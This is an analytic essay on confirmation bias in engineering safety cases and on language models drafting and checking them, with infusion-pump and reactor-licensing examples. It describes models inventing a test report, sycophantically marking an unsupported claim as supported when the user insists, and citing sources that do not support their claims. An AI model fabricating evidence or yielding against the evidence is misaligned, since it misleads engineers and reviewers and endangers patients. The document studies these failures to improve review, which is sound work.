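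Engineers argued about this on the System Safety mailing list in early 2014, after a member recommended an article by the chair of the US Chemical Safety Board. In one thread, *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) explained why she preferred rules that prescribe a procedure. She wrote that a company that has to follow a set process does not choose which information to give the regulator and cannot ignore negative evidence. She added that some American companies were promoting safety cases as a way around strict procedures, and that US regulators lacked the resources to evaluate the arguments.

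She also pointed out that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. This is weak evidence because, as she said in the same discussion, accident rates depend on a country's culture and technology as well as its regulations, so a proper comparison would need scientific evaluation.

Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway's environmental control system, replied that every regime is open to confirmation bias if developers supply the evidence. Developers can choose which facts to present, and it is often hard to tell from a neat test record how good the test was. For instance, if a regulation required a lockout test, the testers could still choose conditions in which the lockout was likely to work.

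Another member of the list, Squair (2014), gave an example from aviation in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration hypothesized that the lithium batteries in a new airliner were safe, and they confirmed this with the tests that the agency's guidance called for. The airlines then tested the hypothesis again by flying the aircraft, and some of the batteries caught fire. Prescribing the tests had limited Boeing's choices, but it had not ensured that the tests would reveal the problem.

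### Replies from people who write and assess safety cases

Tracy White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, accepted that an author sets out to argue that a system is safe, but replied that the author can claim only what the evidence supports. White had prepared a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, so White expected to show that it made the train safer, but the evidence showed that it increased the overall risk and that removing or disabling it would be safer.

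This is a good example of someone abandoning a conclusion they had set out to support, but White could do so because somebody had done the analysis and the result was available. Confirmation bias also affects which analyses people do. White rightly argued that ignoring unfavourable evidence would be dishonest under any kind of regulation, but the people who guessed 12, 14 and 16 had no such evidence to ignore, because they had not thought to try 137.

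The philosopher and safety specialist Peter Ladkin doubted that safety cases carry any special bias. In *NYTimes*, Ladkin (2014) showed that "safety case" has several meanings in British law and international standards. For example, the law on offshore oil and gas installations prescribes in detail what a safety case must contain, so the contrast between safety cases and prescriptive rules does not hold everywhere.

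In a later message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin added that confirmation bias is a psychological phenomenon, so critics would have to show that it occurs when individual assessors read a safety case. These assessors see much the same arguments and evidence as people who certify airliners, and some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. Ladkin had taught logic for decades and worked closely with perhaps a dozen assessors, and he had seen no systematic bias.

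His comparison with airliners is a strong objection to the idea that safety cases are worse than other methods, but both could still have a serious bias. His own observations are weaker evidence because a colleague would struggle to notice the bias. A reviewer who never thinks to ask about battery changes looks just like one who has considered them and found no problem.

Hawkins largely accepts Leveson's criticisms but thinks better practice can address them. He argues that good practice includes finding out why a system may be unsafe. In his method, the author treats the top goal as a question to investigate and stops after each level of the argument to look for challenges to it. For the pump, the author would have to look for reasons to doubt the list of three causes before writing G2, G3 and G4.

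Most definitions of an assurance case require a convincing argument that the system is safe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests changing the definition so that a safety case argues, without bias, for both the "safe" and the "unsafe" characteristics of the system. It rejects Leveson's proposal to concentrate on showing that a system is unsafe, because this could create a bias in the opposite direction. It also holds that a well-evidenced case can succeed without establishing its top claim, since people need to know if a system is not yet safe enough. By this standard, a pump case that ended by reporting that nobody had tested the lockout would be successful.

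So Leveson and her critics agree that somebody should look hard for reasons the system might be unsafe. They disagree about whether people will do so when their task is to write a safety case and their employer wants approval. There is little evidence on how people behave in that situation.

### Asking how a claim could be false

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested whether the notation people use to write a safety argument influences its structure. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, cited the experiment as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. The experiment concerned how people construct arguments, so it does not show whether GSN makes reviewers more likely to accept a hollow one.

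His 2019 paper mainly describes what happened when QNX changed its own approach. QNX makes an operating system for cars, trains, medical devices and other products where failures can be dangerous. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six safety cases for it, all of which satisfied the auditors. Each case contained a GSN version of the argument for the auditors and a Bayesian belief network version for the company's own safety engineers. The network calculates how much confidence the evidence gives in the top claim.

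For its 2018 certification, QNX asked its engineers to record every doubt they had about the system's safety and then tried to eliminate each one. The engineers raised many doubts and eliminated most of them, but more than twenty turned out to be real problems that the earlier cases had missed. QNX could fix some immediately. The others would take longer to fix and led to thirteen concession requests to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not fully meet part of a standard and sets out a plan to correct this.

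One of the problems concerned static analysis, in which software checks code for likely errors without running it. QNX required programmers to publish the results whenever they submitted a code change for review. For each earlier safety case, the programmers had said, when asked, that they were following this rule, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer.

This time, QNX asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone had not followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the author did not always publish new results for the revised version. They had been worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

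The engineers also questioned whether customers received reports of safety-related bugs on time. QNX investigated and found that it did not always keep to its regular schedule. The engineers then questioned the tests in which they deliberately caused faults in the core of the operating system, and found that these faults did not properly represent the random errors in real use.

These findings are encouraging, but they come from one company's before-and-after account, without a control group. This was at least the seventh safety case for the same product, and any new method might have found problems. Hobbs also favours the approach, and he does not report how many hours the engineers spent or how many of the problems could have caused harm. A fair test would give two similar teams the same product and the same time, and ask only one to look for reasons it might be unsafe.

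The static analysis example is stronger evidence than the total of more than twenty. QNX had asked about the same rule for each earlier case and received a reassuring answer. Some programmers already knew about the exceptions, so the new wording probably prompted them to mention what they knew. Extra effort or a new notation would not explain this as easily.

QNX's experience also shows why a company might not want to ask such questions. Its six safety cases had satisfied auditors, but when it looked harder, it found a list of problems and made thirteen admissions to its certifier. Hobbs remarks that the method may not suit a company trying to get an inadequate product certified.

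### What a language model adds

The manufacturers of the Nimrod spent four years on a safety case that supported what everyone already believed, that the aircraft was safe. A language model could draft such a case in minutes, and the risk of accepting a hollow argument is greatest when the engineer who asks for it is already convinced that the system is safe.

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump has sold an older model for ten years without hearing of a lockout failure. The engineer in charge of the new safety case assumes the new pump is safe too, although nobody has tested the lockout on version 4.2.

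The engineer gives a language model the company's files and asks it to argue that over-infusion is adequately controlled, so the request already contains the conclusion. The model writes a clear argument and cites a report under G4, LT-114, that does not exist.

A more careful model might point out that the files contain no lockout report. If the engineer replies that the team must have tested the lockout because it always does, the model might then apologise and mark G4 as supported. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user, even against the evidence, *sycophancy*, and the training on human approval described earlier can encourage it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

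The engineer now reads a finished case that matches what they expected. An engineer writing the case by hand would probably have looked for the lockout report to copy its number, and found that it didn't exist. Because the model has already supplied a citation, the engineer no longer has this reason to look. They could still check the citation, but they would have to think of doing so while reading an argument they already believe.

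The case then goes to an assessor who knows the older pump, has heard no complaints about it, and is under pressure from a hospital that needs the new one. The assessor opens the dose-limit and motor-fault reports, finds both good, and approves the case. Neither the engineer nor the assessor has lied, and each may be reassured by the other's work.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, but rarely on safety cases:

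| Step in the pump example | Nearest evidence | Tested on safety cases? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer expects the pump to be safe and looks for support | Hobbs's experiment on notation; QNX's before-and-after account | Only partly, and without language models |
| The model supports the conclusion it is given | Liang and colleagues' prompts that gave an assistant a commercial interest, which increased unverified claims | No |
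| The model gives way when the engineer insists | Agreeable behaviour in ordinary conversations | No |
| The engineer checks less because the draft confirms a belief | General research on confirmation bias | No |
| An assessor who hopes to approve the pump accepts the finished case | Automation bias experiments, mostly on people with no stake in the answer | No |

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, and the effects might not simply add together. An engineer embarrassed by one invented report may check every citation in the next case, and a company that knows its models are agreeable may tell its assessors to be stricter.

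Still, a shared belief can make it much more likely that a problem is missed, even if each person is fairly careful. Suppose the engineer and the assessor each have a 30% chance of overlooking the missing lockout report. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the problem 9% of the time. If they share a belief in the older pump that makes the assessor overlook whatever the engineer overlooks, both miss it 30% of the time. If the model's finished draft raises each person's chance of missing the problem to 50%, both miss it 25% of the time when their mistakes are independent and 50% of the time when they share the belief.

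One reviewer who approves documents too readily can also weaken many branches of a safety case at once. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) wrote a program that looks for suspicious approvals and tried it on an example safety case for a train. The program flagged an imaginary reviewer for approving a 29-page report less than three hours after she received it. She had approved almost all of the verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by about 68%. That figure depends on confidence levels chosen for the example, but real companies also rely on a few people to approve many documents.

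On the podcast, Hobbs recommended agreeing on the argument before anyone looks for evidence. The author shows the argument to everyone with an interest in the system and asks whether they would be convinced if the evidence existed. For the pump, the assessor might ask at this stage for lockout tests with new, worn and recently changed batteries. A model that writes the argument and fills in the evidence together skips this discussion. It can also fit the argument to whatever evidence is in the files, so that a test nobody ran never appears as a gap.

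A finished draft can hide problems that an unfinished one would show. The Nimrod safety case left many risks open, and a careful reader could at least have asked about them. A model asked to complete such a case could write a plausible mitigation for every open risk, including some that did not exist, and the reader would have to find the invented ones.

Language models could also reduce confirmation bias. A model has no professional stake in the pump, and an engineer can ask it for twenty reasons why the lockout might fail as easily as for an argument that it works. An agreeable model will probably comply with either request, so the fact that it argued for one side is not evidence about the pump. But if it suggests that the lockout timer might reset when someone changes the battery, an engineer can test that on a real pump. An engineer who already thinks the lockout is reliable has no obvious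 reason to do anything after reading an argument that it is.

A model would not have replaced the programmers at QNX, though. They knew that colleagues sometimes failed to publish new static analysis results, but they had never reported it, so a model working from the company's reports would probably not have found it. The pump manufacturer may likewise have a technician who has seen the lockout behave oddly after a battery change but won't mention it unless somebody asks.

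## Does tracing every claim to its source solve the problem?

The engineer and the assessor who accepted LT-114 would have discovered the problem if either had been required to open every report that the safety case cites. Evidence traceability makes this routine. The company records a link from each claim to the exact passage or data that supports it, and a reviewer can follow the link to check the claim. This would expose most of the faults in the flawed pump case, though some of the checking takes an engineer's time. It would not expose the missing complaints from nurses, because the author never linked to them.

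### Four checks

A reviewer who follows a link can check four things, and each takes more knowledge than the one before.

| Check | Question | Fault it exposes in the pump case | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the source exist? | LT-114, a report nobody wrote | A program with a complete register of documents |
| Version | Is it the right version? | DL-072, which covers software 3.8 | A program can find the mismatch, but an engineer decides whether it matters |
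| Content | Does it contain what the author attributes to it? | "Immediately", where the testers found "within four seconds" | A language model, with some errors |
| Support | Does the finding support the claim for this system? | 500 lockout presses without a battery change | An engineer |

A company can easily check whether a cited internal document exists. A manufacturer normally keeps a register of its test reports, so a program can look up LT-114 and find no entry. A program can also list every item of evidence that has no source, like the 49 items in Ikhwantri and colleagues' study.

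Published work is harder to check because no register covers all of it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the software could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one that its databases did not cover. Asking a language model may be no better. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and let them search online. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model scored 56%, but only by rejecting almost everything, including 88% of the valid references.

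A program can check the version by comparing the software the testers used with the software named in the claim, provided that somebody recorded both. It also has to know whether a newer document has replaced the cited one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked models whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct record of replacements, the models did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the models caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they did with no record, using only the documents' texts. Labelling the record as incomplete or unverified brought three of the four models most of the way back to their text-only performance, including the false alarms.

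An engineer then has to decide whether a mismatch matters. If the developers had only changed the screen colour in version 4.2, instead of rewriting the dose-limit check, DL-072 might still be good evidence.

Models are most useful for checking whether the content of a source supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum. The claim cites a calculus textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum. A program can confirm that the link works, but a person or model has to read the passage to notice that it contradicts the claim.

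Researchers have measured how well models do this. The checker in *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers, found 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its warnings were justified. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims.

These rates may not hold for other material. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. A pump manufacturer would need to try its checker on its own test reports, with known errors in them, before relying on the checker.

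The last check, support, depends on facts about the system that may not be in the source. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked a model for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. It gave values between 207 and 211 gigapascals, which are right at room temperature. None of the answers mentioned temperature, though the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090°C.

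The model answered from memory, but a link to the alloy's data sheet would not have solved the problem. The room-temperature figure would have passed the checks for existence, version and content, and still been about 70% too high for a part at 1,090°C. When Lybeck and colleagues asked which factor mattered most, the model correctly named temperature. A model can therefore help by listing the conditions a value depends on, but an engineer has to establish how hot the part gets.

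### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A company that wants a model to cite its files can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives passages from source documents and writes from them. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks, often of several hundred words.
2. A second model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
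3. When the system has to write a section, it retrieves the chunks whose numbers best match the request.
4. The language model writes the section from those chunks, usually with citations.

Tracing every claim to its source helps ensure that the sources exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a system that retrieves only from a fixed collection cannot retrieve a source with an invented web address. But the model can still put an invented figure next to a real link.

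*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory in which an unfinished Microsoft tool, running GPT-4o, drafted a safety chapter for a reactor test facility. The design document limited leaks from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The draft gave 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the sources. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both much newer models, gave the correct limit from the same prompt.

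Nuclear safety analysts who read the draft found that it included equipment from other types of reactor, such as an emergency core cooling system that this design does not rely on. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. The analysts still estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the usual time.

Some of the errors depended on retrieval. When Sinha Roy and colleagues accepted chunks with only 20% relevance to the request, the draft included many features that are plausible for a nuclear plant but had no clear basis in the project's documents. When they required 100% relevance, the draft stayed close to the sources but left out details such as wind and snow loads. The model that converted the chunks into numbers could process only text, so values in tables tended to be missing from the draft. This could be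 serious for an infusion pump, because a manufacturer would probably keep the dose limits for its 60 drugs in a table.

A model may also write a sentence from memory and then attach a citation that looks suitable, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains. One experiment found this in up to 57% of citations, but it used a single model and deliberately altered documents. Engineers do something similar when they remember a result and then look up the report, which is harmless if the report supports the result. A model, however, may attach a passage on the right subject that does not contain the finding.

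### How often do cited sources fail to support the text?

Recent measurements range from 1% to more than 60%, largely because researchers count different things.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked, and for all the leading commercial models, more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the pages supported the facts attributed to them only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who clicked on a few links and glanced at the pages would greatly overestimate how well the sources supported the report.

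*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations by ten models and found that 30.6% distorted their source, for example by dropping a qualifier or adding a claim the source did not make. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on biomedical questions. Almost all the citations led to real publications, but only 37.4% fully supported the claim.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) reports much lower rates. Seven model configurations were given the same search results and asked about facts that had recently changed. Between 1.0% and 9.4% of the answers cited a page that contradicted them.

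| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | The page contradicts the fact, omits it or leaves it uncertain | 23% to 61% for leading commercial models |
| Seo and colleagues | The sentence distorts its source | 30.6% overall, 12.3% to 44.9% by model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | The paper does not support the claim | 15.9%, with another 46.7% only partly supported |
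| Walters and colleagues | The page contradicts the answer | 1.0% to 9.4% |

Onweller's group counted a citation as a failure if the cited page did not mention the claim, but Walters's group did not. A safety reviewer should use the stricter standard, since a lockout report that does not mention the lockout is useless as evidence. However, Onweller's group did not test private collections of documents, and a company's files are tidier than the open web.

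A closer comparison may be Vectara's leaderboard, on which models summarise a document they are given. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported claims at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026. In 2025, Lybeck and colleagues quoted rates from 1.3% to nearly 30% from the same leaderboard. The two ranges cover different models and perhaps different documents, so they don't show a trend.

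Giving a model more to read does not necessarily help. When Onweller's group raised the number of searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed relevant. If the same happens with company files, a model that drafts a safety case from hundreds of reports could cite the right reports and still misstate their findings.

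Models also cite pages they have not opened. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. It searched once, opened no pages and answered yes, citing the company's own website, but Chriss's successor had taken over in March. In tests by Walters's group with fixed search results, models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they had opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened. Putting the right page in the prompt helped even more. One model endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player 14 times out of 50 when it had to find the page, and never when it was given the page.

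### The Energy Department's reactor chapter

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had drafted part of a licence application for a nuclear reactor. The tool, Gordian, comes from the startup Everstar and uses RAG. Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part.

A US reactor developer may need two sets of safety documents, because the Energy Department authorises demonstration reactors and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones. The team gave Gordian a preliminary safety analysis that experts had written for the department's authorisation process, and had it write the equivalent chapter for the NRC. The reactor was a generic gas-cooled design that no company was about to build.

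Gordian produced 208 pages in about a day, which the department estimated would normally take a team of people four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes the controls. Experts wrote instructions for each step of the drafting, called "skill modules", which covered what every section required, how the two sets of rules corresponded and how the tool should check its own work. They also allowed it to make only statements for which it could cite a source.

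An expert then reviewed the chapter for accuracy, consistency and missing information, and described it as "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first version of an engineering document, so the expert was praising the chapter as a first draft, not as ready to submit. The department also reported that Gordian had identified gaps in the source documents, which is valuable because a model could easily have filled them with plausible text.

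The main weakness concerned numbers. A department spokesperson said Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. The department did not publish the passages concerned, so the example here is invented. Suppose a design document gives a normal coolant temperature of 700 to 750°C and a safety limit of 850°C, and a draft cites the correct page but gives the normal operating range as 700 to 850°C. The document exists, the version is right, and both numbers are on the page, but operators who followed the draft could run the reactor right up to its limit, with no margin for a fault.

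Neither a rule requiring a citation for every statement nor a program that compares numbers would catch this. *VERITYGATE* (2026) found a similar pattern when it applied four sets of rules to model-written text about structured data. After one round of corrections, Claude Sonnet's text contained no errors in the evidence it cited or the things it named, and only one wrong number in 150 examples, but 841 claims still broke the rules on claim type. Software can check that "850" appears in the source much more easily than it can check that 850 is the right kind of number.

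The demonstration is good evidence that a model can produce a long, cited draft quickly, but it provides little evidence about the draft's accuracy. Neither the department nor Nuclear News gives a count of errors. The one-day figure also leaves out the experts' work on the instructions and the review. If the chapter had five cited statements per page and checking each one took a person five minutes, the whole check would take about 87 hours, or roughly 11 working days. The total might still be well below four weeks.

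The department planned a tool to record and resolve discrepancies, and an AI "reviewing agent" to check drafts against NRC guidance. In July 2026, it awarded $60 million over three years to a project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, to use AI in reactor development, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

### What a trace record should contain

The essay *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* supports using AI tools in licensing but objects that nobody has set formal requirements for recording what the tools did. It predicts that an NRC reviewer will eventually want to know which version of the model wrote a section, whether the tool's configuration has changed since, and whether the reviewing agent's results can be independently verified. A trace record should cover these points as well as the source of each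 claim.

Here is a possible record for the dose-limit line in the flawed pump case, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, in full | G2: The pump refuses any programmed rate above the library's maximum |
| Source | DL-072, revision 2, with the file's digital fingerprint |
| Exact passage | Section 4.1: "The pump refused all 60 rates above the maximum" |
| Conditions of the evidence | Software 3.8; production pumps; one rate for each drug |
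| Conditions of the claim | Software 4.2; adults on general wards |
| Origin of the link | Language model, with its version, instructions, settings and the date |
| Checks completed | Existence and version by a program; content by a model and then an engineer; support not yet checked |
| Contrary evidence | An engineer searched the complaints file up to 1 March and found nothing about dose limits |
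| Open problem | The software versions differ, so the team must justify the result or repeat the test |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anybody edits the file. Recording the conditions of the evidence separately from those of the claim lets a program detect a mismatch, such as 3.8 in one and 4.2 in the other.

The record should cite the exact passage, because a reader given only a link to a whole report still has to find the passage that supports the claim. In the Idaho test, Claude cited document and section numbers for each technical statement, whereas ChatGPT only listed its sources at the end. Automatic checkers benefit too. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given the right evidence than when software had to search for it.

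If a model checks the content, the company should also keep the model's answer and the passage it used, as *GauntletScore* does, so a person can see how it reached a verdict. The record should be separate from the text of the safety case, because links to sources can disappear when a model revises a document. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports one research tool produced after reviewing its own work contained no citations. The company should therefore recheck a claim whenever it changes.

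### How many citations should a reviewer check?

Reviewers of large projects cannot read everything closely. The NRC's review of NuScale's small reactor took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026). That is about seven and a half minutes per page for reading and all other review work.

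The obvious shortcut is to check a random sample. Suppose a safety case has 60 citations, 6 of them bad, and the reviewer checks 10. The first citation has a 54 in 60 chance of being good. If it is, the next has a 53 in 59 chance, and so on. The chance that all ten are good is:

(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.32

The reviewer will miss all six bad citations about 32% of the time. A single bad citation is much harder to find.

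| Citations checked, out of 60 | Chance of missing all 6 bad ones | Chance of missing a single bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 83% |
| 25 | 3% | 58% |
| 57 | 0% | 5% |

So checking a sample of 25 citations is a good way to detect a careless author, but it could easily miss a single invented test. To have a 95% chance of finding one bad citation, the reviewer would have to check 57 of the 60, which is almost as much work as checking them all. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad citation on opening it, which is unlikely for errors like the confusion between safety limits and operating ranges.

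An automatic checker can read all 60 citations. If it performed as well on pump documents as the legal checker did in *GANDR*, it would miss a single faulty citation about one time in eight, while a person who checked ten at random would miss it five times in six. The checker would catch only faults that are visible in the passage, and the engineer would still have to judge whether each passage supports its claim.

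The reviewer's time is better spent on the citations that matter most. For each one, the reviewer can ask whether the top claim would still hold if the cited finding were false, and how badly somebody could be hurt. In the pump fragment, G1 depends on the dose-limit, motor-fault and lockout reports and on the hazard log, so the reviewer should start with those four. If LT-114 is the only bad citation, this method will always find it, as long as the reviewer asks for the report and the raw records.

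The reviewer could then check six of the other 56 at random. If one of the 56 is bad, the reviewer would miss it 89% of the time, slightly more often than with a purely random sample of ten. This trade-off is worthwhile if the 56 are mostly background material. Random checks are still useful because the reviewer may misjudge which citations matter, and an author who knows which ones the reviewer will check may take less care over the rest. If any citation is invented, the reviewer should stop sampling and check everything from the same author or model.

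### Links that nobody opens

A page full of links looks well supported even if nobody follows them. Seo and colleagues note that people rarely check the pages a model cites, and Onweller and colleagues warn that working, relevant links could create a false sense of trust. A company that adds a link to every line of a safety case might therefore make its reviewers less careful.

Source links could also make reviewers rely less on the model. People rely less on a machine's answer when it is easy to check, and a link that opens at the right sentence makes checking a claim's content very easy. A link to a 200-page report gives much of the same reassurance but doesn't make checking easy. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger among safety reviewers.

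Companies can make it harder for reviewers to accept a citation without checking it. They can record which sources a reviewer opened, although a reviewer can open a report without reading it. A better test is to show the reviewer the passage without the claim and ask for the finding in one sentence. A reviewer who writes "the pump stopped within four seconds" will probably notice if the claim is that the pump stops immediately.

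### What the author left out

The most serious objection is that tracing checks only what is in the safety case. LT-090, the real lockout report, would probably pass all four checks if the engineer had not heard about the battery changes. Reviewers have no link to follow to the nurses' complaints, or to the patient's button, which the generic breakdown left out.

Automatic checkers share this limit. *GANDR* splits an answer into separate claims before checking them, and acknowledges that its test could not detect claims lost in the splitting. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that scoring models only on whether their statements are supported rewards them for saying less. Requiring them to cover all the relevant facts changed which models looked best, but this was possible because the researchers had a complete list of those facts, and a safety engineer never has a complete list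 of hazards.

A strict citation rule could increase omissions. When corrected, the more capable models in *VERITYGATE* dropped some claims they could not support. Dropping a claim such as "the lockout works" is desirable as long as the gap stays visible, but it is dangerous to drop a sentence such as "the lockout timer may reset when someone changes the battery", which an engineer ought to investigate precisely because there is no report on it yet. A drafting tool should therefore have to cite a source for every claim that the system is safe, but be free to raise a possible hazard without one.

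The company can find some omissions by tracing in the opposite direction, recording where the safety case deals with each complaint, failed test and hazard log entry. A program can then list the items with no recorded link to the safety case, which would include the three early doses. An engineer would have to decide whether each item matters and whether the safety case deals with it adequately. But this works only for problems that someone has written down, so it would not find an early dose that a nurse noticed and never reported.

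## Which review methods find the gaps that a fluent text hides?

If a nurse saw a pump give a dose early and never reported it, no trace record would list that dose. Somebody would have to ask what happens to the pump's lockout timer when the battery is changed to find the problem, and a well-written argument gives the reader no reason to ask. Reviewers can try to raise such questions by arguing against the case, studying the system before reading the draft, or having a second language model criticise the draft. Most measurements of how well these methods work come from outside safety review.

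### Keeping a doubt open until somebody answers it

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that engineers search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) as systematically as they search for hazards. They consider a case finished only when the team has dealt with every known doubt and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how their software keeps track of doubts:

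1. A reader attaches a doubt to any part of the argument. It can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing.
2. Until somebody has investigated the doubt, the software treats that part as unsupported, along with everything that depends on it, up to the top claim.
3. The investigator builds a small argument for the doubt. If the argument is sound, the doubt is *sustained*, and the team has to change the case or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a minor risk.
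4. If the argument fails, the doubt is *refuted*. It stays on file as a comment for later reviewers who have the same worry.

In the pump case, a reader might attach the doubt "the lockout timer may reset when someone changes the battery" to G4. G4 and G1 would then be unsupported, no matter how well written the rest of the case was.

This is a good defence against fluent writing, but it works only if a reader first doubts something. The software treats every step and every item of evidence as sound until a reader objects, and it automatically checks only whether the evidence is present, not whether it is good. If a language model wrote a report called LT-114 and the author attached it, the software would count G4 as supported.

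In *eliminative argumentation*, the author lists reasons why the top claim could be false and tries to refute each one. QNX took much the same approach when it found more than twenty problems that its earlier safety cases had missed.

A long list of refuted doubts can also mislead, because a company could fill its file with easy doubts and refute them all to look thorough. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn about this tactic and suggest a standard record for each doubt. The record covers who raised the doubt and what they know about the subject, what prompted it, which component and conditions it concerns, why it matters, how the team resolved it and what risk remains. They derived these fields from 46 papers and tried them on two systems, but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers.

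Graydon and Lehman raise the more basic objection that some published defeaters are just causes of failure, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary hazard analysis ought to cover anyway. They ask whether searching for defeaters adds to that analysis or replaces it, and at what cost. In the pump case, "the battery may run out" is a hazard and belongs in the hazard log, but a hazard analysis could easily miss "the testers never changed the battery", which is a doubt about the argument.

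### Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?

Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to compare each claim with its opposite, the *counterclaim*. Good evidence should be much more likely if the claim is true than if the counterclaim is. One way to express this is a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

weight = (P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

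Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. A weight near 1 means the evidence is strong, near 0 means it is worthless, and below 0 means it counts against the claim.

Suppose the pump might have a flaw that causes an early dose after one in 20 battery changes. If the testers pressed the button 500 times and never changed the battery, a flawed pump and a good one would both pass with probability 1, so the weight is zero. If they changed the battery 100 times and pressed the button after each change, a flawed pump would pass with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.006, so the weight is about 0.99.

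The same comparison exposes DL-072, since the tests on version 3.8 would have gone equally well whether or not the rewritten check in version 4.2 works. Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar example and mostly recommend judging the probabilities as low, medium or high instead of inventing numbers.

The calculation assumes that the evidence is real. If LT-114 listed 100 battery changes, it would get a weight of 0.99 although nobody ran the test. The reviewer should also ask how likely the citation would be if there had been no test. A language model might cite a lockout report 95% of the time when one exists and 80% of the time when none does (invented figures). The citation would then have a weight of only 0.09, so the reviewer needs the report itself and its raw records.

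### Writing the case for the opposite conclusion

A *countercase* is an assurance case arguing that the original top claim is false. For the pump, its top claim would be "over-infusion is not adequately controlled". Anyone trying to support this would soon check the complaints file, which probably has the best evidence for it, while someone defending G1 has no such reason to look there.

A countercase can be as unsupported as the case it opposes, particularly if a language model writes it. It is therefore most useful as a guide to what reviewers should look for, and they should count only what they find.

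Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend that different people argue for and against a safety case. They accept that developers will argue for the conclusion they want, as a defence lawyer does, and propose appointing challengers to look for flaws. They write about the most advanced general-purpose AI models, but the method would also suit safety cases for simpler equipment, such as a pump.

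The company first picks a team with varied expertise. The team then looks for weaknesses in its own argument, using checklists and *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that the case has failed and suggest the most likely reason. Experts from the same company who did not help build the case review it next, and outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers review it last. The team revises the case after each round.

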